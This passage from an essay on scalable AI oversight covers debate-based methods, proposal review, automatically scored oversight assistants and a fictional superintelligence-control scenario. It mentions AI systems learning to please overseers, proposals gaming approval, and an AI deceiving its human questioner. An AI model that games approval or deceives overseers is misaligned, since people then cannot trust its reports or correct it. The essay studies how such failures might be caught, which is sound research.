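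The method rejects true arguments that are too delicate, because it can't distinguish them from delicate false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe way to fail, and they think people should distrust conclusions that depend precisely on many vague judgements. Barnes and Christiano's pessimism still applies wherever a decision has no stable argument. The dispute is therefore partly about how often real decisions resemble a survey of drug studies rather than a long proof.

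The method can also take a lot of work. The estimator's work includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the span has to stay small. The paper shows that the method takes less work than checking the entire argument when ρ is much smaller than q. In a chain where every step has to be right, ρ equals q and this advantage disappears.

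All of this assumes that people judge the final subclaims correctly. The theorem is also about training, so an AI that learned this way might give reliable answers that its user still couldn't explain. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability badly, which shows that even experts can miss a flaw in an argument of a few pages. Three of the paper's authors later found and corrected the mistake.

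### What the optimists ask people to trust

Some debate researchers have aimed for people to understand every answer they use. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the hope that whenever people rely on an AI's answer, the support for that answer ends in something a human "fully understood". Other optimists think people can manage with less understanding.

The researcher Eric Drexler holds that people need to understand proposals more than the processes that produce them. A city choosing a flood barrier needs to know what each design would protect, what it would cost and how it could fail. It doesn't need to know how an AI system found the design, just as it doesn't need to know how an architect thinks. Other AI systems can check each proposal for problems.

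This is a strong argument, because a proposal can be short and stable even when the search behind it was enormous. People also get a real choice if different systems offer different designs. But the city still has to trust that the proposal includes the consequences that matter, that the reviewers would find and report what it omits, and that whoever builds the barrier follows the design. Using several reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes, and Ross and colleagues found that more capable models deviated in more similar ways. If proposals compete for the city's approval, training or selection can also favour proposals that merely read well.

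Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the AI research organisation Transluce, addresses this last problem by changing what earns the reward. He proposes specialised AI assistants that help people oversee other AI systems. Many oversight tasks are hard to do but easy to check, so a program can score an assistant's attempts automatically. Using more computing power then produces better explanations.

One task for an AI assistant is to describe what makes an artificial neuron inside a language model respond, such as dates. A second model uses the description to predict when the neuron will respond to new text, and a program compares these predictions with the neuron's actual responses. A vague but pleasing description scores badly because it leads to poor predictions. A small model that Transluce trained this way wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, a far larger general model. Steinhardt concludes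 that assistants could become superhuman at oversight before general AI systems do.

Scoring explanations against reality is the best remedy here for selection by approval, but the user has to trust the scoring. Scoring a neuron's description relies on a second model, so training can favour wording that suits that model rather than a human reader. For other tasks, such as finding prompts that lead a chatbot to give harmful advice, a language model also judges the results. Overseers also want to know many things that can't be checked against a measurement, such as whether a report left out something important.

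Steinhardt would judge the finished assistant by whether people can answer probing questions about the system after using it. *AgentGUI* (2026) uses a small test of this kind, in which eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about what an agent had done, what it had produced and where it had gone wrong. Such tests measure comprehension rather than satisfaction, but someone has to think of the right questions and know the answers.

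*What Success Might Look Like* goes furthest, with a fictional company head, Alice, who controls work she can't understand. Her company's AI is superintelligent, and each night her assistant Bob, a copy of it, turns the latest research into interactive models. In the morning Alice questions him, he adjusts the models, and after a few hours they settle on the decisions she has to make. She needs to know what the AI does to things she recognises, much as a shopper can tell that a kettle is broken without knowing how to make one.

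The essay addresses several common objections. AI systems from another company check Bob's work. People review decisions both at the time and much later, so that Bob doesn't learn just to please Alice in the moment. Alice also has to work hard, because the arrangement would eventually fail if people like her stopped paying attention.

But the essay doesn't claim to show how to build such a system. It assumes that researchers have already found ways to make AI follow human instructions and want honest feedback. Charlie, a human who questions Bob each morning, could not catch an AI that meant to deceive him, and the essay relies on another AI to do that.

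Alice can choose between options and foresee the results as far as Bob's models are right. She can independently tell that they are wrong only by noticing effects in the world around her. A shopper who buys a faulty kettle can notice that the water stays cold. But in Alice's world, AI also controls most of the information people receive, so news that something had gone wrong would usually have to reach her through an AI.
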